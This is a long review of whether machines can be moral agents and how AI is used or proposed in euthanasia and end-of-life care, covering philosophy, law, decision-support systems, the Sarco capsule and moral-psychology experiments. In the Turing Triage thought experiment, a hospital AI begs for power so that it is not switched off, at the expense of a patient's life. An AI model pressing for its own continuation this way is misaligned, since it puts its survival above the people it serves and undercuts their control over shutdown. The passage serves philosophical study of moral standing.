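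Empathy can mislead people, as when a healthy stranger pities a man who is content with life on a ventilator at home. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that an agent can also learn about pain from its known signs in the brain or from somebody's report. A machine that feels nothing would lack a quick and useful guide to other people's suffering, but it could still learn a good deal about it.

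Motive is harder to encode. The goal in HERA's causal models is only an entry that a programmer types in. Researchers could test motive better by checking what the machine's decision depends on. Suppose it chooses the injection for the woman who asks to die. If a drug could ease her breathing and she then wanted to live, a machine acting for her sake should change its decision. If her relatives stood to inherit, or another patient needed the ventilator, the decision should stay the same. Researchers could rerun the case with each change, which they can't do with a human killer. A machine that passed would at least make the choices a compassionate person would make.

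Véliz would say that it still didn't care about her. She describes a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. She thinks the robot is following an instruction, and that the person's aching arms are not a *reason* for it to help, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching feels like.

The simplest way to program reluctance is to apply a fixed penalty to the score of any killing. In the earlier utilitarian calculation, a penalty of 20 units would lower the threshold for the injection from a 3.2% chance of recovery to about 2.6%. The program would kill less often, but its reluctance would be only a slightly stricter threshold. A reluctant person also looks for alternatives such as sedation, asks the patient again, and wonders whether she has misunderstood. A programmer could require all of these steps before any irreversible act. The program could also record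 that it had overridden a serious duty, but it would still lack the remorse that a person may feel for years, even if she would make the same choice again.

But compassion doesn't always make people careful. Watching someone suffocate is hard to bear, and a relative may hurry to end it partly for his own relief. Semler mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration can't distort their decisions. Pity can distort decisions too. DeBaets warns that machines might have the opposite fault and get stuck in an endless loop of weighing priorities while someone needs help.

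### The view that function is enough

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), describe "functional morality" as the ability to assess and respond to moral challenges. It varies with how independently a machine acts and how sensitive it is to ethically relevant facts. An autopilot has plenty of independence but little sensitivity, while MedEthEx has the reverse. Neither independence nor sensitivity requires feelings, although a machine might need something that functions like emotions to be highly sensitive to those facts.

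Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders (2004) defend a bolder view they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt its rules to experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. In their view, an agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentions. A machine that decided to inject the woman could therefore be accountable for her death without having intended anything.

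Véliz objects that tornadoes also do harm without human help. Floridi and Sanders can reply that tornadoes don't learn. Her stronger objection is that calling someone a moral agent already implies that we can praise or blame them. She also worries that if we call machines moral agents, the people who design and install them may escape blame. This worry is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that Floridi and Sanders are wrong about what machines can do.

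Floridi and Sanders's definition gives little help with mercy killing. Under it, a machine that killed the woman to free her bed would be just as accountable for her death as one that killed her to end her distress. The machines differ in intention, which Floridi and Sanders treat as a matter of responsibility rather than accountability.

### The view that moral agency needs feeling

Véliz uses the idea of a moral zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. If someone asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the person gave, since it has never felt pain. Her argument can be set out in steps:

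1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, since otherwise nobody could hold it responsible.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires caring about the thing that makes it a reason, such as another person's pain.
3. A being that has never felt pleasure or pain can't understand another's pain or care about it.
4. There is not enough evidence that algorithms feel anything.
5. So we should not regard algorithms as moral agents.

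If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents would need consciousness, which he reserved for full ethical agents. A program without feelings could list "values" and rank them by number, but it would not value anything.

Semler gives the fullest reply. She distinguishes what pain feels like from what an observer can know about it. Someone who lacked only the feeling could still know that causing pain is bad, that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain changes their behavior. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough to work out one's obligations. She adds that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what its suffering is like.

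Véliz allows for cases like the octopus. She requires an agent to have felt something, but not every kind of pain, and accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. Everyone who worries about octopuses meets that requirement. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, because no being without any feelings has yet shown moral understanding. But she asks why a little experience of one's own should make the difference, when it tells us so little about lives very unlike ours. For example, a person who has been sad may still badly misunderstand depression.

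Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions doesn't produce moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their failures may come from poor rational self-control rather than a lack of empathy.

Semler makes a stronger case for moral judgement in machines than for compassion. She argues that a machine without feelings could still want other people to fare well and act on that desire. This seems closer to benevolence than to compassion, which most people think of as partly a feeling. Whether benevolence is enough depends on the definition of mercy killing. If Semler is right about beliefs and desires, a machine could meet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions, which concern only what the killer believes and aims at, but it would not meet a definition that requires the killer to be moved by pity.

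### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reach a conclusion similar to Véliz's in their work on autonomous weapons. One of their arguments is that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so nobody could program a machine to exercise it. Semler answers that this is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. The argument is also somewhat weaker now that language models learn from examples instead of following a written moral code.

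Their other argument would apply even to a machine with perfect judgement. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it as the claim that deploying a weapon that decided as well as a human would still be wrong, because the weapon can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare the weapon with a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. Most people would object to sending him, although he never breaks the laws of war. A machine feels no hatred, so they also compare it with a sociopathic soldier who isn't moved by moral reasons at all. They accept that large enough benefits could outweigh their objection.

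The best reply is that real soldiers often have bad motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same could be true of euthanasia. Relatives may want an inheritance and doctors may be exhausted, while a machine has nothing to gain from the woman's death. But this protects her only if the people who chose the machine's goals had nothing to gain either. A hospital that was short of beds could build its own interest into the software, and every copy would then act on it.

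The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is less troubled that robots lack feelings. In *Moral Appearances* (2010), he agrees that robots which merely followed rules would resemble psychopaths and could be dangerous. But he points out that people can't inspect one another's feelings either, and rely on how others appear. He therefore suggests that a robot which learned to appear convincingly emotional could take some part in moral life. Such an appearance may be acceptable in a companion robot, but it is more worrying in one that discusses euthanasia with a dying woman, who might agree to a lethal injection partly because she wrongly believed the machine pitied her.

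A utilitarian may think it doesn't matter whether a machine can act from compassion, because the injection stops the woman's suffocation just as quickly whether the agent giving it feels pity, greed or nothing. DeBaets similarly holds that a machine's decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human does the killing.

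This objection is correct about a single injection with a known result, but motives also affect what an agent does when circumstances change. If the woman hesitated at the last moment, a doctor who cared about her would stop, whereas an heir might pretend not to notice. A machine that passed the test of changed facts would stop too, so this is a reason to want the right dispositions, but not necessarily the right feelings. Feelings matter more directly if the patient wants the person who ends her life to understand what is happening to her and be sorry about it, because a machine that feels nothing can't give her that.

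### The Turing Triage Test

*The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow, 2004) proposes a test for when a machine has the moral standing of a person, and remorse is central to it. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In its scenario, a fire cuts the power to a hospital, and the senior medical officer must choose which of two patients to keep on life support, knowing that the other will die. Then the battery of the hospital's diagnostic AI begins to fail. The AI can converse like a human, and it begs for power. She can save the AI by cutting off the remaining patient's life support, or save the patient by switching off the AI, which would destroy it permanently. The machine passes the test if her second choice is a moral dilemma of the same kind as the first, which requires that it sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient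 die.

Sparrow thinks that if being a person only required abilities such as reasoning, self-awareness and long-term planning, future machines would qualify. They might eventually surpass humans so far in these abilities that the officer would always have to save the machine. He takes this as evidence that this account of persons is wrong. In his own account, a person is a being for whom others can sensibly feel remorse, grief and sympathy. The officer might dream for years about the face of the patient she let die, but Sparrow thinks nobody could seriously be haunted this way by a machine.

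His reason is that we cannot know whether a machine's expressions match anything inside it. He imagines one that looks like a filing cabinet and shows pain or happiness by flashing lights. An engineer explains the patterns, then returns to say that she had read the wrong manual and that different lights mean pain. After that, people could never be sure what the machine felt, or whether it felt anything. A lifelike face would not remove the doubt, because people would know somebody had designed it.

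Some patients can't express anything either. Nobis's paralysed patient can't even blink, yet nobody doubts that she is a person. Sparrow could answer that she belongs to a kind of being that normally has an expressive face and body. But that makes a machine's standing depend on what it is made of and how it looks, which seems a poor guide if it really suffers.

#### Responsibility for a death

The test concerns what people owe to a machine, but Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people?*, also uses it to decide whether a machine can be responsible for its actions. He argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment makes sense only if punishing an innocent machine would wrong it. Execution would be the worst such wrong, so if destroying an innocent machine would not wrong it, no lesser punishment would either. So only a machine that passes the test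 could be responsible for a death.

On this argument, a machine that gave the woman a lethal injection by mistake would not be to blame. Switching it off afterwards would be a repair or a precaution, and if her family wanted to hold someone responsible for her death, they would have to look for someone other than the machine.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is probably the one from responsibility to punishment. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that a zombie is responsible if it harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Companies are also a difficulty for Sparrow, because courts fine them for causing deaths, though nobody would let a patient die to save one. He could reply that these fines ultimately affect people. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to respond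 appropriately when humans blame them. Blame could likewise make a hospital machine safer by helping to correct it, but this wouldn't necessarily mean that the machine deserved the blame.

If the machine isn't responsible, it may be unclear who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. In the woman's case, a programmer may have set the threshold for killing years earlier, a manager may have bought the system, and a doctor may have trusted its estimate of her prognosis. Perhaps none of them decided that *she* should die. A hospital could reduce the problem by requiring a named doctor to examine her and approve the injection, but this works only if the doctor has enough time and information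 to reject the machine's estimate.

### Mercy in criminal law

Criminal courts already have to decide how much a killer's compassion should count. In England and Wales, mercy killing is murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence. However, the Sentencing Act 2020 lists the offender's belief that the murder was an act of mercy as a factor that may reduce the minimum term she must serve before she can apply for release.

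Frances Inglis killed her 22-year-old son Thomas with an injection of heroin in 2008. He had severe brain damage and could not say what he wanted, as in version 2 of the ventilator case. She believed she was ending his suffering. A jury convicted her of murder. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, explaining that the law of murder does not distinguish between killing out of malice and killing out of love. But the court reduced her minimum term from nine years to five.

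Article 114 of the Swiss Criminal Code creates a separate offence for killing someone for honourable reasons, especially compassion, at their genuine and insistent request. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, whereas ordinary intentional homicide carries at least five. The article requires both the motive and the request, so it could cover a doctor who gave a lethal injection to the woman who asks to die, but not one who did so from the same compassion when she could not state a wish.

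The English provision refers to what the killer believed, while the Swiss one names compassion. If machines can have beliefs but not feelings, as Semler's argument would allow, a machine could in principle meet the English description more easily than the Swiss one. For now, neither country can convict a machine of homicide, so a court would have to consider the people who used it. If the woman in version 1 had insistently asked to die, a doctor who acted out of pity in setting the machine to kill her could receive a much lighter sentence under the Swiss rules than a manager who did so to free her bed.

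## Machines in real end-of-life decisions

No machine is known to have decided by itself to end a patient's life. The systems people have built or announced each handle part of the decision.

| System | Its part in the decision | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop program with a robotic syringe, Australia | Asked three questions about competence, then gave the injection | Four legal deaths in the 1990s |
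| Amsterdam choice model | Shows what share of intensive-care doctors would withdraw treatment | Built from doctors' answers to invented cases |
| Swedish mortality predictor | Estimates the risk of death within 30 days | Built, but staff had not yet used it when researchers interviewed them |
| Classifiers of Dutch euthanasia reports | Read a report and say whether the review committee approved | One experiment on 72 reports |
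| Capacity test for the Sarco capsule | Would decide whether a person is competent to choose death | Announced by 2022, not working at the capsule's only use in 2024 |

METHAD and the programs that predict patients' preferences could also advise doctors, but researchers have tested them only on published or hypothetical cases.

### How colleagues would decide

Dutch doctors may withdraw life support that they consider futile, but futility has no uniform definition. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) models how doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals make this choice. The method comes from economics, where researchers infer what consumers value from their choices.

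Doctors from both hospitals first met specialists in choice experiments and listed the criteria they thought they used. The final version had twelve criteria, each with two to four levels. Age, for instance, could be 40, 55, 70 or 85. Software combined the levels into fictitious patients, varying the criteria as independently as possible so that the answers would show the weight of each one. The researchers removed combinations that made no medical sense and, after a pilot with 23 doctors, replaced the written stories with plain forms.

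Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 finished the experiment, 26 of them specialists and 10 still training in intensive care. Each judged 25 patients and chose to continue life support, continue it for a trial of one week, or withdraw it. The model gives each option a score:

Score = constant + Σ (weight × level of the criterion)

Share of doctors choosing an option = e^score / (sum of e^score over the three options)

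Withdrawal always scores 0, so the weights show how each criterion makes the other two options more or less popular. Take a 70-year-old who is slightly frail, had 6 to 12 months to live before she was admitted, is suffering severely and not improving, and would leave intensive care with badly damaged lungs but no other new impairment. She finds the expected disability acceptable. (She is an invented example, and the percentages come from applying the published weights by hand.)

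| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Her suffering is limited, not severe | 48% | 35% | 16% |
| She is 85, not 70 | 9% | 33% | 59% |
| She finds the expected disability unacceptable | 3% | 17% | 80% |

Age could change the score for continuing treatment more than any other criterion, followed by the values of the patient or family, expected lung and heart problems, and frailty. The form lists frailty, life expectancy and future disability separately, so part of the effect of age may be a judgement that older people have less claim to treatment. But the highest category for life expectancy is "more than 5 years", which covers both a 40-year-old who might live to 90 and a 70-year-old who might live to 80. Some of the doctors may have used age to account for that difference.

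The doctors had also expected the length of further intensive care to influence them, but it made no detectable difference. This supports the method, since people can't always say what their decisions depend on. Alternatively, the estimate may have meant little to them because the forms never named a disease.

The output is the percentage of colleagues who would choose an option, such as withdrawing treatment. Even if 80% would withdraw, withdrawal may be wrong, and the 80% isn't the probability that it is right. The figure carries some weight in the Netherlands, where the professional standard helps determine what counts as futile, but most doctors can be wrong about the same thing. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their system may reinforce majority opinion. They hope to reduce this risk by showing the percentage without recommending an option. But a young doctor who learns that only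 3% of her colleagues would continue treatment may find it hard not to take that as a recommendation. They also report that in similar experiments the general public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did.

The model fits the doctors' choices reasonably well but far from exactly. It gave the option a doctor chose an average probability of about 45% (geometric mean), compared with 33% for guessing among three options. All the patients were hypothetical, and each form described a single moment, whereas doctors normally reassess a patient for days and keep talking to the family.

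The woman on the ventilator doesn't fit the form, because it has no category for someone with 20 days to live and includes a question about how disabled she will be after leaving intensive care. It also has no separate entries for her values and her family's. The question about values is whether future disability would be acceptable, so the form can't record whether she wants to live for her remaining 20 days or to die.

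### When doctors call treatment futile

Whether ventilation is futile for her depends on its purpose. It can't cure her, but it can keep her alive for 20 days, which may be all she is asking for in version 3. Prince and colleagues argue that AI could help with such disputes without settling what futility means. They distinguish four approaches that hospitals already use and ask what software could add to each.

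On the quantitative approach, treatment is futile if the chance of benefit is too low. A program might estimate that chance better than a doctor, but it can't determine whether the cut-off should be 1% or 0.1%. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a patient may reasonably want to take a very small chance if the alternative is certain death.

The qualitative approach is to consider whether the life that treatment makes possible would be good enough. For example, bowel surgery on a permanently unconscious patient may succeed but leave her unaware of everything. A preference predictor could suggest what she would have thought. Software could also list where the family and doctors agree and disagree, and which disagreements are about facts. Such a list seems the most useful proposal for version 3. If the woman's family expects her to recover, the doctors need to explain the prognosis. But if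 the family understands it and still wants her to have her 20 days, a better explanation won't end the dispute.

Other doctors withhold treatment because it costs too much or because another patient needs it more. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell families that nothing more can help when the real reason is expense. They suggest ranking patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiplying the two ranks. This would make the reason visible, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. Two patients next to each other in the cost ranking are one place apart whether their treatments differ by €1,000 or €1 million.

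The remaining approach relies on a fair procedure, usually review by a committee. One proposal is to survey the local community about when treatment is worth continuing, and then have a program compare the positions in a dispute with the results. This could protect a patient from a doctor with unusual views, but it could also count against a patient who has unusual views. Most people might say that 20 days of feeling suffocated are not worth living through, but the woman in version 3, who would live through them, disagrees. If the public is more willing than doctors to withdraw treatment, a program based on public opinion would support her choice less often than one based on doctors' choices.

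Prince and colleagues want doctors or courts to keep the final decision. They would require a program to be at least as accurate as the people it assists, though they don't think accuracy alone justifies using it. They also accept that a program whose reasoning nobody can explain might be worth using if it were more accurate. That view is harder to defend in futility disputes than elsewhere in medicine because, as they say, a lack of openness about doctors' reasons is one of the main causes of such disputes. A family that already distrusts the doctors may also have to dispute a program's output without knowing how it was reached.

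### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A program that predicts death can change what happens to the patient. For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 doctors, nurses and managers in Sweden. The county council had developed a tool to estimate a patient's risk of unexpected death within 30 days of an emergency visit. None of the interviewees had used it yet, so they could only describe their hopes and fears.

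They hoped that a warning would make staff stop and think about what a dying patient wanted, and spare some patients from being taken to hospital only to die in an ambulance or an X-ray room. But one compared the prediction to a death sentence and worried that staff would then "not bother" to treat the patient. Others worried that patients would find the score in their online records, that inexperienced doctors would trust it too much, or that the public would suspect the hospital of trying to save money or obtain organs.

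If staff do less for a patient because a program expects her to die, her death will appear to confirm the prediction. Suppose that 20% of patients with some condition would survive with full treatment, but that doctors have been withdrawing it from half of them, regardless of who would have lived. Only 10% survive, so a program trained on these records predicts a 10% chance of survival. If the hospital then stops treatment whenever the predicted chance is below 15%, doctors will withdraw it from everyone and nobody will survive. The next version of the program will predict 0% and appear accurate, even though 20% of the patients would have survived with full treatment.

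Prince and colleagues point out that doctors' prognoses already have this problem, and a widely used program could spread it further by learning from the results of its own advice. They suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This helps, but it may introduce a different error. If doctors mostly withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, those who remain in the data are healthier than average, and the program overestimates everyone else's chances. The most informative patients are those who received full treatment despite a poor prediction, sometimes because their families insisted, and a hospital that always followed its program would have no such patients.

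The same thing could happen to the woman on the ventilator. If her doctors withdraw it today because a program predicts she has 20 days to live, no one will ever be able to tell from her records whether she might have recovered. This matters even if she freely asks to die, because she is probably relying on the same prognosis.

### Reviewing euthanasia in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, euthanasia and assisted suicide have been legal since 2002 if a doctor follows six due care criteria. The doctor must:

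1. be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered;
2. be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement;
3. inform the patient about her situation and prospects;
4. conclude, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative;
5. consult at least one independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion;
6. end the patient's life, or help her to end it, with due medical care.

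Afterwards the doctor reports the death to the municipal pathologist, who sends the file to one of five regional review committees. About 95% of cases are straightforward, and committee members review them online. They discuss the rest at meetings. If a committee finds that the doctor did not meet all the criteria, it must inform the prosecution service and the health inspectorate.

*Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* (Spitale, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could read the committees' published reports, using the 72 available in English. The researchers planned to sort these into eight categories based on the law, but the accuracy figures cover only whether the committee agreed that euthanasia was justified. It agreed in 56 cases and disagreed in 16.

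They compared three programs. The first used logistic regression, which gives a weight to every word or short phrase that appears often enough, then adds up the weights to choose "yes" or "no". The second, BART, is a fairly small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used it to estimate whether "the committee agrees that euthanasia was justified" followed from each report. They instructed the third, GPT-4, to answer yes or no.

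| Method | Correct | Approved cases it called unjustified | Disapproved cases it called justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 56 of 72 (78%) | 0 | 16 |
| Logistic regression | 67 of 72 (93%) | 0 | 5 |
| BART | 63 of 72 (88%) | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 72 of 72 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's perfect score shows good reading comprehension but very little about its moral or legal judgement. The committees wrote these reports to defend verdicts they had already reached, so the answer was in the text. The reports had also been public for years, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. It did badly at first because Spitale and colleagues asked whether "everyone" agreed that euthanasia was justified, and it answered "no" whenever anyone in the report had objected. They changed the question to ask about the committee and tested the new version on the same reports.

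The mix of cases was also very different from a committee's normal work. In 2022, according to their annual report, the committees received 8,720 notifications and found that the doctor had broken the criteria in 13 cases. A program that approved every case would have been right more than 99.8% of the time but useless, because it would have missed all 13. The important measure is how many of those 13 a program would catch, and the logistic regression missed 5 of the 16 disapproved cases in the study even though its input included the verdict. Spitale and colleagues suggest next testing programs on the case descriptions that committees receive before they decide, which would be a much better test.

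Because difficult cases are rare, they also trained GPT-3.5, an earlier language model, to invent more. Committees could use invented cases to train new members without revealing anything about real patients, and programmers could use them to train classifiers. Of 50 generated reports, the researchers judged 30 plausible and 10 implausible, and the other 10 broke off at the length limit. In one implausible report, parents took their 15-year-old son to Switzerland for euthanasia, and another went off topic into greenhouse gases.

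The instructions to GPT-3.5 also contained an error. The researchers asked for a case in which the committee decides whether a patient "can have access to assisted suicide", but Dutch committees review a case only after the patient has died. A trainee who learned from such reports might misunderstand the whole procedure. The researchers specified each verdict in advance and had the model generate the facts, so a classifier trained on the reports would learn which facts GPT-3.5 associates with a verdict, and these may differ from the facts that persuade a committee.

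### What the law would allow

The Dutch committees are interested in technology because their workload keeps growing. *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (2025), a legal study, considers three possible uses, which Dutch law treats differently: assessing requests, carrying out euthanasia, and reviewing cases afterwards.

A doctor may use software to help assess a request, such as by estimating the prognosis or searching for treatments she has overlooked. But the law requires the doctor to be satisfied that the criteria hold, so she can't leave that judgement to a program, and she may be liable if she relies on a faulty program. The law also requires the independent consultant to be a doctor who sees the patient, so software can't fill that role either. Software is probably least helpful for judging whether suffering is unbearable, since that depends so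 much on the particular patient. It may also do badly with psychiatric patients, whose wish to die can be a symptom of the illness.

Only doctors may carry out euthanasia, because only they are exempt from the criminal ban on killing on request. A doctor could presumably use a programmed pump or a monitor while remaining in charge. If a machine started the injection without the doctor, it would be hard to argue that a doctor had ended the patient's life with due medical care.

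**Reviewing** leaves the most room for machines. The secretary of a committee decides which notifications look straightforward, and the statute sets no method for this, so a program could help to sort them. The committee, whose members are experts in law, medicine and ethics, gives the verdict. Parliament would have to change the law before a program could approve even the simplest case alone.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention euthanasia, and its list of banned practices doesn't appear to cover software that doctors use lawfully in medical care. But it classes many medical devices as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services and systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts. Software that reviewed euthanasia cases might fall into the last group, although the review committees are not courts. Providers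 of high-risk systems have to use suitable data, manage risks and make human oversight possible. People affected by some of these systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, and in a euthanasia review that person would usually be the doctor, since the patient has died.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as deciding eligibility for health services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that adopted a program like the Amsterdam model would still have to follow existing rules on medical devices and patient data.

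### The Sarco capsule

The Australian campaigner Philip Nitschke has gone further than anyone else in handing parts of the procedure to machines. Prospect magazine describes the computer he used in Australia's Northern Territory, where assisted dying became legal in 1996. Its three questions were meant to check the patient's mental competence, and a robotic syringe then gave the injection. Four people died this way within eight months. The software was very simple, and the law also required doctors to assess each patient.

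Nitschke's later invention, Sarco, is a capsule for assisted suicide rather than euthanasia, because the person inside activates it by pressing a button. proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) reported that Nitschke's organisation, Exit International, was developing an AI test of mental capacity that it hoped would replace psychiatrists.

The test played no part in the capsule's only use, in September 2024, when a 64-year-old American woman with an immune disease died in a wood in the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen. Thubron, in *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI to decide who can end their life*, quotes Nitschke as saying that the test "wasn't working" at the time. A Dutch psychiatrist had assessed the woman in the usual way. The headline overstates the article, which describes a plan for later capsules, including one designed for couples. Users would talk to an avatar online, and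 passing the test would allow the capsule to operate for the next 24 hours. Farrant (2026), in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide who can end their life*, reports that in January 2026 Nitschke was still saying AI could "one day" replace psychiatrists in assessing capacity.

Assisted suicide is legal in Switzerland if the helper has no selfish motive, but the cantonal authorities had warned that they would prosecute anyone involved in using the capsule, as Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide* reports. Police arrested Florian Willet of The Last Resort, the organisation behind the death, and he spent 70 days in custody before they ruled out intentional homicide. The case was still open in mid-2026. Two Federal Supreme Court rulings of 28 May gave prosecutors access to relevant documents from a lawyer and a colleague who had advised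 the organisation, according to Swissinfo's *Sarco-Kapsel* (2026).

Nitschke's proposal addresses a real problem. Psychiatrists can disagree about capacity, some are reluctant to assess people who want to die, and a good test would apply the same standard to everyone. However, Thubron mentions no trial comparing the test with psychiatrists' assessments. Even a fairly accurate test would be unsafe if people could keep retaking it. If someone who lacks capacity has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, she has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. An online avatar might also not detect a relative beside the screen prompting the person being tested.

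Another difficulty is that the capsule would still work if the person lost capacity later in the 24-hour period. A psychiatrist's assessment can also become out of date, but a doctor or relative who is present can notice a change and ask the person to wait. In *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond*, van Kolfschooten asks who would be responsible if such technology failed. In ordinary euthanasia the doctor is responsible, but here the manufacturer, the people who provided the capsule and even the user might share responsibility.

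## How people judge a machine that ends a life

Psychologists use short stories to study how people would react to a machine that ends a life. Some people read about a human doctor or nurse, others read the same story about a robot, and the researchers compare their ratings. For some decisions but not others, people often give different ratings depending on whether a human or a robot made the decision. Psychologists call this pattern the human–robot asymmetry in moral judgement.

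In an early study using the trolley problem, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save four than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. The medical experiments measure approval instead of blame and involve patients whose wishes matter.

### A robot nurse and a patient who refuses

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied forced medication, a milder way of overriding a refusal. The story is set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it. The nurse, either a woman called Lena or a robot called Lena-X, knows that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician and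 respects the refusal. Participants rated ten statements about the nurse's actions, such as whether they were "morally right" or "inhumane", from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers so that a higher score meant more approval.

The first experiment involved 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo. When the nurse forced the medicine on the patient, participants rated a robot nurse 0.97 points lower than a human one. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, the ratings did not differ significantly. Three more experiments each added a detail to the story.

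| Added detail | Participants | How far the robot scored below the human for forcing the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 0.97 |
| Colleagues praise the nurse's work | 981 (with the next row) | 0.58 |
| Colleagues doubt the nurse's abilities | | 0.68 |
| The patient is no worse the next day | 267 (with the next row) | 0.56 |
| The patient dies of a sudden illness the next day | | 0.70 |
| A human or an AI doctor gives the order | 500 | About 0.7 |

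(The published figure for the last experiment is 1.44, but the accompanying statistics suggest that it adds together the gaps for the two kinds of doctor.)

The gap remained after all these changes, so people weren't objecting only because they assumed that a robot would be bad at its job. They had no general dislike of robot nurses either. In the last experiment, they approved most of a robot that defied an AI doctor to respect the patient's refusal. People preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal but, oddly, preferred an incompetent one to follow orders and force the medicine on the patient. The researchers found no such reversal for the robot.

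In this story, the nurse can respect the patient only by disobeying the physician. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the experiments can't show whether people like robots that respect patients or robots that question bad orders. The use of force may matter too. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a similar story in which nobody forces the patient to take anything. They expected participants to find the human's behaviour more acceptable than the robot's, but the results did not support this. Participants did rate the human as warmer and more responsible.

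Laakasuo and colleagues also read the story of the robot forcing the medicine on the patient to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought that would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others would have preferred her because they could ask her for a reason or appeal to her sympathy.

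### Turning off a ventilator

The most direct evidence on mercy killing comes from eight later experiments by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. They report 5,837 participants in total, though the samples they analysed add up to 5,785.

Most of the experiments use a story set in 2051. Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A senior physician or an advanced AI reviews his data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. The doctor, human or robot, then either turns off the ventilator or keeps it on. Andy has expressed no wish, so turning off the ventilator is non-voluntary passive euthanasia. He shows no distress, unlike the woman on the ventilator who can't state a wish. Participants rated six statements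 from 1 to 7, including whether the doctor "did what was right", and the researchers again averaged the answers.

In Study 1a, with 628 English-speaking participants, the decision to turn off the ventilator scored 0.76 points lower when the robot made it (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). Study 1b repeated the experiment with 301 Czech speakers and found a gap of 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90). Neither study found a significant gap for the decision to keep the ventilator on. Participants in both studies generally approved more of turning it off than of keeping it on. The robot doctor therefore lost approval for the decision people preferred, unlike the robot nurse, which had lost approval for the decision they liked less.

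#### Who recommends and who decides

Hospitals usually plan to have software advise and a doctor decide. Studies 2a and 2b tested whether that arrangement satisfies people. One agent recommended turning off Andy's ventilator, and another reviewed the recommendation and turned the ventilator off.

| Who recommends | Who decides | Study 2a (285 Finnish speakers) | Study 2b (401 English speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
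| Senior physician | Junior physician | Baseline | Baseline |
| AI | Junior physician | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| AI | Robot | −0.81 | −1.04 |

(The middle row follows from the published comparisons by arithmetic.)

Leaving the final decision to a human recovered only about half of the lost approval. The AI in this story recommends that a particular patient die, whereas the Amsterdam choice model only shows the percentage of colleagues who would withdraw treatment. People might object less to a percentage, but the study did not test this.

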